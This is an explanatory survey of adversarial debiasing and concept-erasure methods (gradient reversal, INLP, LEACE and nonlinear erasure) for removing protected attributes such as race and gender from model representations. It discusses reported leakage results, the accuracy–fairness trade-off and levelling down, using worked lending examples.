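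Developers can attach the adversary at different points. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, attach it to the predictor's output, because they want fair predictions whatever the earlier layers encode. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, attach it to the representation, so that nothing computed from the representation can depend on the attribute. Aïvodji, Bidet and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial training approach for local data debiasing*, apply it to the data itself, training a network to change people's records as little as possible while preventing the adversary from predicting which group a record came from.

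### Gradient reversal

Elazar and Goldberg place a *gradient reversal layer* between the representation and the adversary. Each training step works as follows:

1. The layer passes the representation on unchanged, and the adversary guesses the attribute from it.
2. Training adjusts the adversary's weights to improve the guess.
3. Training also computes how the representation should change to improve the guess. The layer multiplies this adjustment by −λ, so the representation changes in the opposite direction.
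4. At the same time, the error on the label adjusts the representation in the usual way.

The number λ sets how strongly the adversary affects the representation.

### An update rule with a safeguard

With simple reversal, a step that improves the prediction can still help the adversary. Zhang and colleagues add a term to prevent this. Write L_P for the predictor's error, L_A for the adversary's error, and ∇ for the gradient with respect to the predictor's weights. Training moves those weights against the direction

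∇L_P − proj(∇L_P onto ∇L_A) − α∇L_A.

The first term reduces the prediction error. The second removes the part of the first that lies along the adversary's gradient, so that reducing the prediction error cannot also reduce the adversary's error. The third increases the adversary's error, with strength α.

As an invented example, suppose a loan model has one weight for the applicant's neighbourhood and one for the bank statements. Raising the first by 2 and the second by 1 would reduce the prediction error fastest. Raising only the neighbourhood's weight, by 1, would help the adversary most. With α = 0.5, the terms add up like this:

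| Term | Change to neighbourhood weight | Change to statement weight |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce prediction error | +2 | +1 |
| Remove the part that helps the adversary | −2 | 0 |
| Increase the adversary's error | −0.5 | 0 |
| Total | −0.5 | +1 |

Without the second term, the neighbourhood's weight would rise by 1.5, which would help the adversary. Without the third, the weight would not change, but Zhang and colleagues expect that the randomness of training would still end up helping the adversary.

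### The adversary's inputs determine the fairness measure

The same rule can enforce different fairness measures, depending on what the adversary receives:

- For demographic parity, it receives only the prediction.
- For equalized odds, it receives the prediction and the true label.
- For equal true positive rates alone, it receives the prediction, but trains only on people whose true label is 1.

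In the loan example, training for demographic parity would push the model away from the bank-statement rule, because an adversary that sees only the lender's decision can guess an applicant's group correctly 74% of the time. Training for equalized odds would not, because that adversary also knows who repaid. Repayment alone lets it guess correctly 90% of the time, and seeing the decision doesn't improve its guess.

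The paper's definition of equalized odds mistakenly requires the prediction and the protected attribute to be independent given the prediction, which is true of any model. The independence should be conditional on the true label, as in the formula just below the definition.

Zhang and colleagues prove that if both networks converge, the adversary gains nothing from the prediction. If the adversary also guesses as well as possible, the model satisfies the chosen fairness measure. The proof does not show that training will converge. It also assumes that the adversary's error is a convex function of its own weights and a concave function of the predictor's, which they acknowledge is untrue of most neural networks.

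A weaker adversary gives a weaker guarantee. If the adversary can detect only linear relationships, for example, the guarantee rules out only a linear relationship between the prediction and the attribute. A more flexible classifier may still find a nonlinear one.

### Using the attribute to cancel its own proxy

A simulation by Zhang and colleagues shows what a corrected model may do. It has two equally large groups, r = 0 and r = 1. Each person has a hidden quality v, which averages 0 in the first group and 1 in the second. The model receives r and a noisy measurement of v, called u. The label is 1 if a second noisy measurement of v, called w, is above zero. In lending, v might be the true state of someone's finances, u their bank statements and w how the loan turns out.

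Ordinary training produces a model with the score

0.7u + 0.7r,

which a standard formula, the logistic function, turns into a probability. The model uses r because u is noisy. Of two people with the same u, the one from group 1 probably has the higher v.

With an adversary enforcing demographic parity, the score becomes

0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6.

The weight on r is now negative. On average, u is 1 higher in group 1, which adds 0.6 to that group's scores, and the term −0.6r cancels this increase. Since u − r has the same distribution in both groups, the score is independent of r. Deleting r would not have achieved this, because u is a proxy for r. A logistic model that received only u could satisfy demographic parity only by giving u a weight of zero.

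The cost becomes clear when two people have the same evidence, u = 1.

| | Ordinary model | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|
| Member of group 0 | 67% | 77% |
| Member of group 1 | 80% | 65% |

The true chances in this simulation are 66% and 79%, and the ordinary model's predictions are close to them. Overall, 50% of group 0 and 76% of group 1 have label 1, while the corrected model predicts an average of about 63% for both groups. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the difference in v is a fair basis for decisions, which the adversary cannot determine.

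The corrected model also requires each new applicant's group as an input and treats people with identical evidence differently. It therefore faces the same objection as gender-specific risk scores, and the law may bar a lender or employer from using it.

### Equal error rates on census data

Zhang and colleagues then tried to enforce equalized odds between men and women in a model that predicts from public US census records whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The last row of the table comes from their counts of right and wrong predictions.

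| | Women, ordinary / adversarial | Men, ordinary / adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Low earners wrongly predicted to earn more | 2.5% / 6.5% | 9.2% / 7.0% |
| High earners the model missed | 44.9% / 44.6% | 36.7% / 43.5% |
| High-income predictions that were right | 73% / 51% | 75% / 78% |

The remaining differences in error rates between men and women are small enough to be chance, so the method worked as intended on this test. But high-earning women gained almost nothing. The adversarial model identified 327 of them, compared with 325 before, and it missed 222 more high-earning men. The error rates became equal mainly because the model got worse at recognising high-earning men and overestimated the incomes of more low-earning women.

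The last row shows the conflict with calibration that Kleinberg and colleagues proved. Before the correction, a high-income prediction was about equally reliable for both sexes, but afterwards it was wrong for almost half the women who received it.

At first, training often stalled at models closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. To get this result, Zhang and colleagues had to increase α steadily during training while shrinking the step size. They call the method "touchy" because it diverges quickly when the settings are poorly chosen.

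### A fresh classifier finds what the adversary missed

Elazar and Goldberg used tweets to test whether protected information is gone once an adversary can predict it no better than chance. Their network predicted either whether a tweet's sentiment was positive or negative, using emojis in the original tweet as labels, or whether the tweet had mentioned another user. The protected attributes were the writer's race, gender and age. The race labels were predicted from the writer's location and words, so the race test concerns dialect associated with race.

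Half the tweets came from each racial group and half had each label, with no correlation between group and label. Race therefore didn't help the network predict the label, and random guessing would identify a tweet's group 50% of the time. A network trained specifically to recognise race was right 83.9% of the time.

With gradient reversal, the adversary's accuracy dropped to around 50% and stayed there. The researchers then froze the representation and trained a new classifier on it, using the same design as the adversary and the same tweets.

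| Task and attribute | Leakage, ordinary training | Leakage, adversarial training | Task accuracy, ordinary / adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% / 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% / 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% / 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% / 72.5% |

Adversarial training removed some information in every case. Leakage, measured as accuracy above 50%, fell by about three fifths for race in the sentiment task, two fifths for race in the mention task, and less than a quarter for gender or age. The fresh classifier did even better on tweets not used in the adversarial training, where it recovered race in the sentiment task with 59.7% accuracy.

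The 56% accuracy is an average over all the tweets, and for some writers adversarial training hid very little. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the sentiment experiment ten times and picked out the tweets that at least nine of the ten fresh classifiers assigned to the same group. There were 946 such tweets among roughly 10,000, and the classifiers were right about 776 of them, or 82%.

As with the X-ray networks, this leakage doesn't show that the network's judgements depended on race. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* found that image models with very different worst-group accuracy can leak a protected attribute about equally. Elazar and Goldberg prove that, with data balanced like theirs, a representation that contains no information about the group ensures both demographic parity and equalized odds. If some information remains, that guarantee no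 longer holds, and a developer has to check whether the predictions are fair.

### Why did the adversary miss it?

Elazar and Goldberg first considered whether the network had learned to hide race only in the tweets it trained on. If so, new classifiers trained on 90% of those tweets should do no better than chance on the other 10%. In the mention task, the new classifiers predicted race correctly 64.3% of the time.

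Most of the leaked information about race came from the part of the network that processes words in sequence, not from its table of individual word meanings. The researchers tested this by combining parts of two sentiment networks, one trained normally and the other trained against five adversaries. A newly trained classifier recovered race with 67.8% accuracy when the sequence processor came from the normal network and the word table from the adversarial one, and with 59.3% accuracy when the sources were swapped.

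Rare words also contributed. Tweets that the fresh classifiers reliably got right contained rarer words than tweets they disagreed on. A word like "Naw" may strongly suggest one group but appear so seldom that training hardly ever adjusts its representation.

None of these findings fully explains why an adversary and a fresh classifier of the same design can get such different results. One plausible reason is that the adversary has to learn from a representation that keeps changing. For example, the representation might contain a number that is positive for one group and negative for the other. Once the adversary has learned this, training can swap the signs, then swap them again when the adversary learns the new pattern. The adversary's guesses are no better than chance on average, but a classifier trained after the swapping has stopped can identify everyone's group.

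Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) suggest two other reasons in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*. The adversary may be too simple to detect all the information, or the attribute may be related to the label, in which case removing every trace of it would worsen the predictions. The second reason would apply to most real lending or hiring data, but it cannot explain the results in the table above, because Elazar and Goldberg had made race unrelated to the label.

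### Stronger and multiple adversaries

If a weak adversary is the problem, a stronger one should help. Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, higher and lower values of λ, and several adversaries at once, each with a different random start. The table shows the lowest leakage each approach achieved.

| | Sentiment, race | Mention, gender | Mention, age |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard adversary | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
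| Larger adversary | 56.2% | 55.4% | 54.3% |
| Different λ | 56.8% | 54.9% | 53.2% |
| Several adversaries | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% |

No approach was best for all three tasks, and none removed everything. The best adversary size also varied by task. An adversary with 8,000 hidden units worked best for gender, but for age it did worse than the standard 300-unit adversary. Stronger pressure also made training unstable. With λ set to 5, the sentiment network never did better than chance at predicting sentiment, and with ten adversaries the network could not learn the main task.

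In a more realistic version of the sentiment task, each label came mostly from one racial group. Leakage was 73.5% with ordinary training, 60.6% with one adversary, 70.8% with two, and 58.6% with five, so adding adversaries can undo most of the benefit of having one. Elazar and Goldberg conclude that developers should not trust the adversary's own score and should verify the result with a separately trained classifier, preferably on unseen data.

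### Tests on images

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, measured gender leakage from a model's predictions instead of its representation. Some leakage is unavoidable because even correct labels give a clue to a person's gender if, for example, women appear more often in pictures of cooking. The researchers therefore trained one classifier to guess gender from the model's predictions and another to guess it from true labels randomly corrupted to be as inaccurate as those predictions. They call the first classifier's accuracy minus the second's *bias amplification*.

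The experiments used two collections of photographs, COCO for recognising objects and imSitu for recognising actions. The best results came from attaching the adversary to the last convolutional layer, near the end of the network. F1 is a measure of accuracy that balances missed items against false alarms.

| | COCO, amplification / F1 | imSitu, amplification / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 9.9 / 53.8 | 20.5 / 40.1 |
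| Balanced training data | 10.4 / 42.9 | 21.6 / 33.9 |
| People blacked out | 5.3 / 41.8 | 10.1 / 22.8 |
| Adversary | 4.6 / 52.5 | 6.6 / 37.9 |
| Balanced data and adversary | 2.5 / 39.0 | 4.6 / 30.4 |

The adversary cut amplification by 54% on COCO and 68% on imSitu, with little loss of accuracy. Blacking out the people reduced amplification less and lowered accuracy far more, because it also hid what they were doing and the objects they were holding.

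Balancing the data, so that each object or action appeared equally often with men and women, did not reduce amplification. Wang and colleagues suspect the cause is unlabelled content in the photographs. Children, for example, may appear in many pictures of cooking and more often with women than with men. A model that associates children with cooking will then predict cooking too often for women, even if the dataset shows equal numbers of men and women cooking.

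Some of the measured amplification may be an artefact. The classifier that guessed gender from the model's outputs was given detailed numerical scores, while the one that used the labels was given only yes-or-no answers, which carry less information. This difference would inflate measured amplification both with and without the adversary, so the reduction is more reliable than the absolute levels.

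A newer paper, *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (Tong, Salaun and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller benefit on imSitu. It used a model that first scores each image for concepts such as "kettle" or "piano" and then predicts the action from those scores. Adversarial training, together with a filter that kept only the strongest concepts, reduced bias by 28% with very little loss of accuracy. The researchers also deleted the concepts most closely associated with gender, but after retraining, the model began to leak gender through other concepts.

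### Tests on clinical data

In *An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning* (2023), Yang, Soltan and colleagues applied the method to a model that screens emergency patients for COVID-19 using blood tests and vital signs. The adversary was trained to predict a patient's ethnicity from the model's prediction and the true diagnosis. The researchers trained the model on patients from Oxford, then tested it on later Oxford patients and on three other English hospital groups. The table shows how much the true and false positive rates varied between ethnic groups, measured as a standard deviation in percentage points, which would be zero under equalized odds.

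| Hospital group | True positive rate, ordinary / adversarial | False positive rate, ordinary / adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 3.87 / 2.24 | 5.74 / 5.39 |
| Portsmouth | 4.90 / 4.80 | 3.61 / 3.61 |
| Birmingham | 9.85 / 9.75 | 5.10 / 3.87 |
| Bedfordshire | 9.64 / 9.54 | 10.39 / 9.70 |

The model's ability to rank patients by risk hardly changed. The variation in true positive rates fell by two fifths at Oxford but by only a tenth of a percentage point at each of the other hospitals. This resembles the chest X-ray results, where fairness at one hospital often did not carry over to another. Many of the differences are also too small to mean much. Bedfordshire had only 144 patients with COVID-19 across all ethnic groups, so a few patients could change its figures noticeably. Yang, Soltan and colleagues acknowledge that the model did not reach equalized odds and suggest that one reason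 may be that a large majority of patients in the training data were white.

Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, tested gradient reversal on a much larger network, an 8-billion-parameter language model that summarises hospital stays. They were concerned about privacy, because a hospital might store the model's representations for search or monitoring, and staff who aren't allowed to read the notes could use those representations to infer a patient's race. They used equal numbers of patients from five recorded racial categories, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. They attached the adversary to the representation of the last piece of text the model reads before it starts writing.

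| Training | Race recovered, linear / nonlinear classifier | Summary quality |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 23.0% / 21.9% | 14.9 |
| Weak adversary, 1,200 steps | 20.3% / 20.6% | 14.5 |
| Weak adversary, 2,000 steps | 22.7% / 22.8% | 14.3 |
| Adversary 25 times as strong, 2,000 steps | 22.8% / 22.5% | 7.2 |

After 1,200 steps the fresh classifiers were close to guessing, but 800 steps later leakage had returned to about the level expected without an adversary. The strongest adversary halved summary quality, measured by overlap with the doctors' own summaries, and still removed almost nothing. This representation had little to remove to begin with, and each figure is uncertain by about 1.6 points, so the table is better evidence that removal can be temporary than of how much the method can remove.

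A different representation from the same model revealed far more about race. When Liu and colleagues averaged the model's internal numbers over the whole text, as search systems often do, a linear classifier recovered race with about 32% accuracy, even from the version that had passed the first test. Training the adversary against this average lowered the accuracy only to 31%. Liu and colleagues suggest that clues to race are spread over many words, so averaging combines them.

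The summaries also revealed race. A classifier predicted race correctly 29.9% of the time from the model's summaries after adversarial training, and 29.8% of the time from the doctors' own summaries. Removing clues to race from one internal representation therefore did not remove them from the model's summaries, which reproduced clues that the doctors had also written down.

### Has adversarial training become more reliable?

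Adversarial removal has also left information behind in recent work on other kinds of data. Paul and colleagues trained a network to predict the age of mice from gene activity while hiding attributes such as the dataset a sample came from. A simple classifier trained afterwards could still recover considerable information about these attributes. Leakage mostly fell as the adversary got stronger, but not consistently.

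*Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026) studied representations of people's voices. Adversarial training reduced gender leakage but was less effective for age and accent. Nonlinear classifiers found information that linear ones had missed, especially about age, so testing only with a linear classifier would have overestimated how much the method removed. A stronger adversary hid more but made the system noticeably worse at recognising speakers.

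Adversarial debiasing also remains unstable. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) repeated it on the census records that Zhang and colleagues had used. The gap between men and women on the paper's measure of unequal error rates averaged 14.2 percentage points, give or take 8.6. The paper's own method, which adds a fixed fairness penalty to the predictor's error and needs no adversary, was more accurate and had a gap of 2.4 points, give or take 1.2. The comparison may favor the paper's method, because researchers have an incentive to tune their own method more carefully than a rival's. Still, a method that needs expert tuning will often perform poorly in ordinary use.

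On the COMPAS data, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) found little difference between ordinary training and LAFTR, an adversarial method that acts on the representation. With LAFTR, the gap in true positive rates fell from 18 to 15 points for gender but rose from 16 to 18 for race. Each method used the same settings on every dataset, so LAFTR might have done better if tuned for COMPAS.

The recent comparison most favourable to adversarial debiasing is *Bias Begins with Data* (2025), which tested many fairness methods on a large collection of datasets. Adversarial debiasing tended to rank well, but its rank varied considerably between datasets, and its gains in fairness often came with a sharp loss of accuracy. Because adversaries are hard to stabilise, some researchers have avoided them. For instance, *BLIND* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) also trains a second network to detect protected information,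 but uses its predictions to weight each training example.

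## Does erasing protected information make decisions better?

Adversarial training is unstable and usually leaves some protected information behind. Other methods, called concept erasure, directly edit the representations from a trained network. The best-known erasure formula has a proof of what it removes, which makes it easier to study whether successful removal improves decisions.

### Repeated projection

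A linear classifier multiplies each number in a representation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cutoff. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, try to remove everything such classifiers can use. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the protected attribute from the representations.
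2. Move each representation the shortest distance that makes the classifier's weighted sum zero. The sum is then the same for everyone, so this classifier can't tell the groups apart.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited representations and repeat until no classifier does better than guessing.

Suppose a lender's network represents each applicant by two numbers, (u, v), and applicants fall into four equally common types.

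| Applicant | Original | INLP, round 1 | INLP, round 2 | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, type A | (−2, −1) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Group 0, type B | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Group 1, type C | (−2, −3) | (−2.5, −2.5) | (0, 0) | (−3, −3) |
| Group 1, type D | (4, 3) | (3.5, 3.5) | (0, 0) | (3, 3) |

The first classifier predicts group from u − v, which is −1 for everyone in group 0 and 1 for everyone in group 1. To make this difference zero, INLP replaces both numbers with their average. Group 1 still has higher numbers on average (0.5 against −0.5), so a second classifier can predict group from those. Removing what the second classifier uses leaves every applicant at (0, 0), so no information remains.

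Real representations contain hundreds of numbers, so INLP can remove many directions and still leave useful information. In a test on word representations, a linear classifier at first separated male-associated from female-associated words perfectly. Ten rounds of INLP cut its accuracy to 54.4%. Removing ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "he" and "she", cut it only to 80.7%.

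### Making the group averages equal

*LEACE* (2023) erases protected information in a single step. It proves that representations don't help a linear classifier predict a person's group if and only if every group has the same average representation. A linear classifier's average score for a group depends only on that group's average representation, so if the representations have equal averages, the scores do too. Under the usual (convex) measures of error, giving everyone that average score then works at least as well as giving scores that vary around it.

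For two groups, the LEACE formula can be written as

r(x) = x − d × [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − m)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d].

Here x is a representation, m is the average of all representations, and d is the difference between the two groups' averages. Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each number in a representation varies and how the numbers vary together. Every representation moves parallel to d, and the fraction determines how far.

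In the example, the groups average (−1, 0) and (1, 0), so d = (2, 0) and the formula turns (u, v) into (v, v). Both groups now average (0, 0), and v is unchanged. Setting u to zero would also make the averages equal, but the average squared change would be 6 instead of 1. LEACE makes the smallest change of any linear edit that makes the averages equal.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) also favours a single projection over 35 rounds of INLP. Once linear classifiers could no longer recover gender, further rounds of INLP had about the same effect as random projections.

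### What linear erasure leaves behind

After LEACE, applicants in group 0 have values of −1 and 1, and those in group 1 have values of −3 and 3. A classifier that measures distance from zero can identify everyone's group, and a hand-picked cutoff of 2 correctly identifies the group for three of the four values. LEACE's guarantee covers linear classifiers trained with a convex measure of error, such as logistic regression. Logistic regression would give every applicant the same probability of being in group 1.

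Ravfogel and colleagues found the same weakness in real word representations. After 35 rounds of INLP, a linear classifier predicted gender with 49.3% accuracy, but a small neural network reached 85.0%. Another kind of nonlinear classifier did no better than chance, so a single failed attempt to recover the information is weak evidence that it is gone.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, applied LEACE to four large vision models' representations of celebrity photographs. On new photographs, linear classifiers recovered the erased attribute with an average AUC of 0.54 to 0.55, while nonlinear classifiers reached 0.86 to 0.90.

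LEACE can also leave linear information about the protected attribute among people with the same label. *LEACE* reports a test on short biographies, in which a classifier predicted each person's profession from the language model BERT's representation of the text. Erasing gender lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3% and cut the typical gap in true positive rates between men and women from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers retrained the classifier on the edited representations, the gap rose to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the improvement.

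He and colleagues prove a result that may help explain this. If the label and the attribute are associated, any edit that hides the attribute from linear classifiers both overall and among people with the same label also destroys all linear information about the label. Suppose the lender in the loan example has a perfect score, 1 for people who repay and 0 for people who default. Since 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 0 repay, the score reveals the group. Subtracting 0.4 from the score of everyone in group 1 and adding 0.4 to the score of everyone in group 0 would equalise the two groups' averages.

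| | Repays, before / after | Defaults, before / after | Group average, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 / 0.6 | 0 / −0.4 | 0.9 / 0.5 |
| Group 0 | 1 / 1.4 | 0 / 0.4 | 0.1 / 0.5 |

A reliable borrower from group 1 now scores only 0.2 higher than a defaulter from group 0, down from 1. Among people who repay, the score now reveals their group, which it did not before.

He and colleagues found both effects in 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. A collapsed lung was visible in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. The table shows AUCs for LEACE and for their own version, which equalises the averages separately among images with and without a collapsed lung.

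| | Original | LEACE | Separate version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering the tube when the diagnosis is known | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Linear diagnosis | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Nonlinear diagnosis | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

LEACE damaged linear diagnosis far more than the separate version did, but it hid the tube no better among patients with the same diagnosis. The separate version is designed for something close to equalized odds, whereas LEACE is designed for demographic parity. The separate version's advantage depends on a strong link between label and attribute. In the celebrity photographs, where most links were weak, the advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

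### Erasing for nonlinear classifiers

*LEACE* conjectures that it is computationally infeasible to keep every nonlinear classifier from recovering the protected attribute without damaging the rest of the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the attribute could be hidden in the representation as if encrypted.

Newer methods come closer to complete erasure than this suggests. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) explains why some earlier nonlinear methods leaked. They transformed the representation and then erased the attribute linearly in the transformed version, where a nonlinear classifier could still find it. Obliviator instead trains a series of networks to reduce a measure of dependence that reaches zero only when the representation and attribute are independent. In the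 paper's comparisons, it preserved more accuracy than earlier methods at every level of erasure. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) projects representations onto fewer dimensions, and in some settings classifiers could then recover the attribute with accuracy only slightly above chance. *MANCE* (2026) adds to existing methods a step that keeps the edited representations similar to those a network would naturally produce.

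In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train one network to compress each representation and another to rebuild the original from the compressed version plus the protected attribute. Training penalizes any dependence of the compressed version on the attribute. They prove that if the second network rebuilds the original perfectly and the compressed version is independent of the attribute, the compressed version contains everything in the original except the attribute. They do not prove that training will reach this point, but in their tests the method preserved more accuracy than the erasure method Obliviator for the same amount of erasure.

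The proof also assumes that the information worth keeping is independent of the attribute. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that without this independence, no method can both keep all of that information and erase the attribute completely. Small departures from independence did little damage in simulations, but the departure may be large in lending. Even the legitimate bank statements in the loan example carry information about an applicant's group, so a representation that keeps them intact also keeps that information.

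### Why removal cannot be both useful and free

Even complete erasure might not help. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* defines two goals for it. Removal is *effective* if it takes out information about the group that ordinary training would have put into the representation. It is *harmless* if the representation keeps everything that helps predict the label when the model is in use. The argument against achieving both is short:

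1. An ideally trained model encodes only what helps it predict the label.
2. If it encodes the group, then the group must have helped prediction in the training data, even with the legitimate evidence taken into account.
3. Removing the group costs nothing only if the group does not help prediction in use.
4. If the model meets the same distribution in use as in training, the group cannot both help and not help.

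In the loan example, using the bank statements instead of group membership lowers accuracy if next year's applicants resemble past borrowers. It raises accuracy only if the link between group and repayment has become much weaker.

Real training differs from the ideal in step 1. Networks can encode a patient's race without using it, and they can rely on an easy shortcut even when a better feature is available. Removing such a shortcut could push a network towards the better feature and improve accuracy even on the same distribution, which the proof does not rule out.

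It also concerns the total information about the label, not who the mistakes harm. When the lender switches to bank statements, most of the reliable borrowers in group 0 can get loans, even if the applicants are the same and average accuracy falls.

### The minimum cost of equal approval rates

If a representation contains no information about the group, any decision rule based only on that representation approves both groups at the same rate. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove how many mistakes this requires when the base rates differ:

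error in group 0 + error in group 1 ≥ gap in base rates − gap in approval rates.

A group's error rate can't be smaller than the difference between its approval and repayment rates. If a lender approves 50% of a group in which 90% would repay, it wrongly refuses at least 40% of the group.

In the loan example, the gap in base rates is 0.8. With equal approval rates, the two groups' error rates therefore add up to at least 80%, so at least one group has an error rate of 40% or more. Since the groups are equally large, overall accuracy cannot exceed 60%, however good the lender's information is. The rule based on bank statements has an error rate of 20% in each group, which is possible because its approval rates differ by 48 points.

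The bound grows with the gap in base rates, and experiments show a similar pattern. Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to a network that predicts tweet sentiment, using equal numbers of tweets in African American English and Standard American English. When half the positive tweets came from each group, INLP lowered accuracy from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the positive tweets came from one group, accuracy fell from 84% to 67%, but the gap in true positive rates between the groups narrowed from 0.45 to 0.15.

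The bound applies to demographic parity. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) considers equal overall error rates and equalized odds instead, because a perfect model can satisfy either even when base rates differ.

### Levelling down

The bound does not prevent a method from making more mistakes than necessary. *Levelling down* means achieving equality by making some or all groups worse off without a corresponding benefit to anyone. In an extreme example, a hospital equalises the rate of missed disease across groups by missing more cases in the group it used to diagnose well.

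In their own experiment, for example, Zhao and Gordon trained networks with an adversary on the same census task as Zhang and colleagues. In that task, 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women were high earners. The error rates below are calculated from the sums and differences they report.

| Strength of adversary | Error, men | Error, women | Gap in rate of high-income predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
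| None | 19.5% | 8.0% | 18.9 points |
| 1 | 19.6% | 9.0% | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 20.1% | 9.5% | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 23.6% | 12.4% | 2.8 points |

Up to a strength of 5, the adversary removed most of the gap and raised each group's error rate by about one percentage point. Increasing the strength to 50 raised both error rates by about three more points and narrowed the gap by only another 0.4. A developer who looked only at the gap would choose the strongest adversary, although it makes more errors for both men and women and is barely fairer.

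In this case, the bound only requires the two error rates to add up to at least about 20%, and they already added up to 27.5% without an adversary. Much of the extra error therefore comes from how the method works in practice, and a better method might avoid it.

### Does removal help when conditions change?

The argument about effective and harmless removal still allows removal to help when the training data is biased and the setting where the model is used is not. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* tested this with 660 training runs on 11 combinations of dataset and attribute, drawn from five medical image datasets and covering sex, age, race and skin type. The researchers treated the original images as unbiased, then introduced one kind of bias at a time into one group by dropping samples to change how common the disease was, corrupting images to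 change how it looked, or corrupting labels. They compared adversarial removal with ordinary training.

When both the training and test data were unbiased, removal left accuracy about the same or lowered it for both groups in all 11 combinations. So removal did not produce the kind of gain that the proof allows.

When the researchers trained networks on biased data and tested them on unbiased data, removing protected information helped the disadvantaged group if the bias affected how the disease looked and the network could easily tell the groups apart, as it can with men and women on chest X-rays. Removal gave little benefit for the other two types of bias. When the groups were hard to tell apart, it substantially reduced accuracy for both groups.

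The researchers suggest that when signs of the group are faint, they are hard to separate from signs of disease, so removing them damages the signs of disease too. When the disease is more common in one group than another, signs of disease also carry information about the group, much as the bank statements do, and an adversary will push the network to discard them.

This may explain why earlier studies disagreed. According to the paper, removal had worked on images of coloured digits but failed on a more complex set of photographs. Colour is easy to separate from the shape of a digit, but signs of age in a scan may be hard to separate from signs of illness.

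These tests used artificial biases, and real biases may be more complicated. Realistic tests are hard to run because they need biased data for training and unbiased data for checking the result. A developer who had unbiased data could usually train on it directly, without removing anything.

### Ten years of fair representations

Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, tested eight removal methods on six datasets. They fitted about 225,000 models, then ran 110,000 fits with software that automatically searches for the classifier that best recovers the protected attribute. This check is much tougher than those in most earlier papers, which used only a few classifiers.

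Most methods offered about the same trade-off between accuracy and equal treatment in their decisions, but they differed greatly in how much information about the protected attribute they removed. With strong settings, methods that add randomness or round the representation to a few values left the attribute predictable at close to chance. With methods that do neither, including gradient reversal, the attribute could often still be predicted well above chance. On the COMPAS data, gradient reversal could produce fair decisions from a representation that still contained this information.

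Cerrato and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain this. If every layer of a network gives different outputs for different inputs, no layer can lose information. The proof assumes that a layer behaves this way whenever its activation function (the curve it applies to each number) does, even if the layer has fewer outputs than inputs. This is not always true, because a layer can drop a feature by giving it a weight of zero. The experiments therefore give better evidence than the theorem does that these methods leave information behind.

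Decisions may look fair because the final classifier is weak. When group membership and the label are correlated, a model that predicts the label poorly will tend to treat the groups alike. At the extreme, a lender that approves everyone achieves perfect demographic parity without distinguishing applicants who will repay from those who won't.

Whether the leftover information matters depends on who receives the representation. A lender that makes only one kind of decision can check those decisions directly, and Cerrato and colleagues recommend better-understood fairness methods for that case. Removal has a more distinctive use when a trusted body cleans a dataset and passes it to others, who may train any model on it. The protected attribute must then be gone from the data, and fair decisions from one model do not show that it is.

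### When is a loss of accuracy acceptable?

A supporter of erasure may reply that equal treatment is worth some loss of accuracy. If the groups repay at different rates because of earlier mistreatment, a society may decide that they should get loans at the same rate anyway. Zhao and Gordon's bound gives the minimum loss of accuracy from that decision. In the loan example, a lender that had perfect information but approved half of each group would refuse 200 reliable borrowers in group 1 and lend to 200 people in group 0 who will default. A default can harm the borrower as well as the lender.

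The case for erasing protected information despite a loss of accuracy is stronger for jobs or college places than for medical diagnosis. When places are limited, rejecting one applicant leaves a place for another, so a less accurate selection can still move opportunities to a group that has had too few. Missing a disease in one patient doesn't help a patient in another group.

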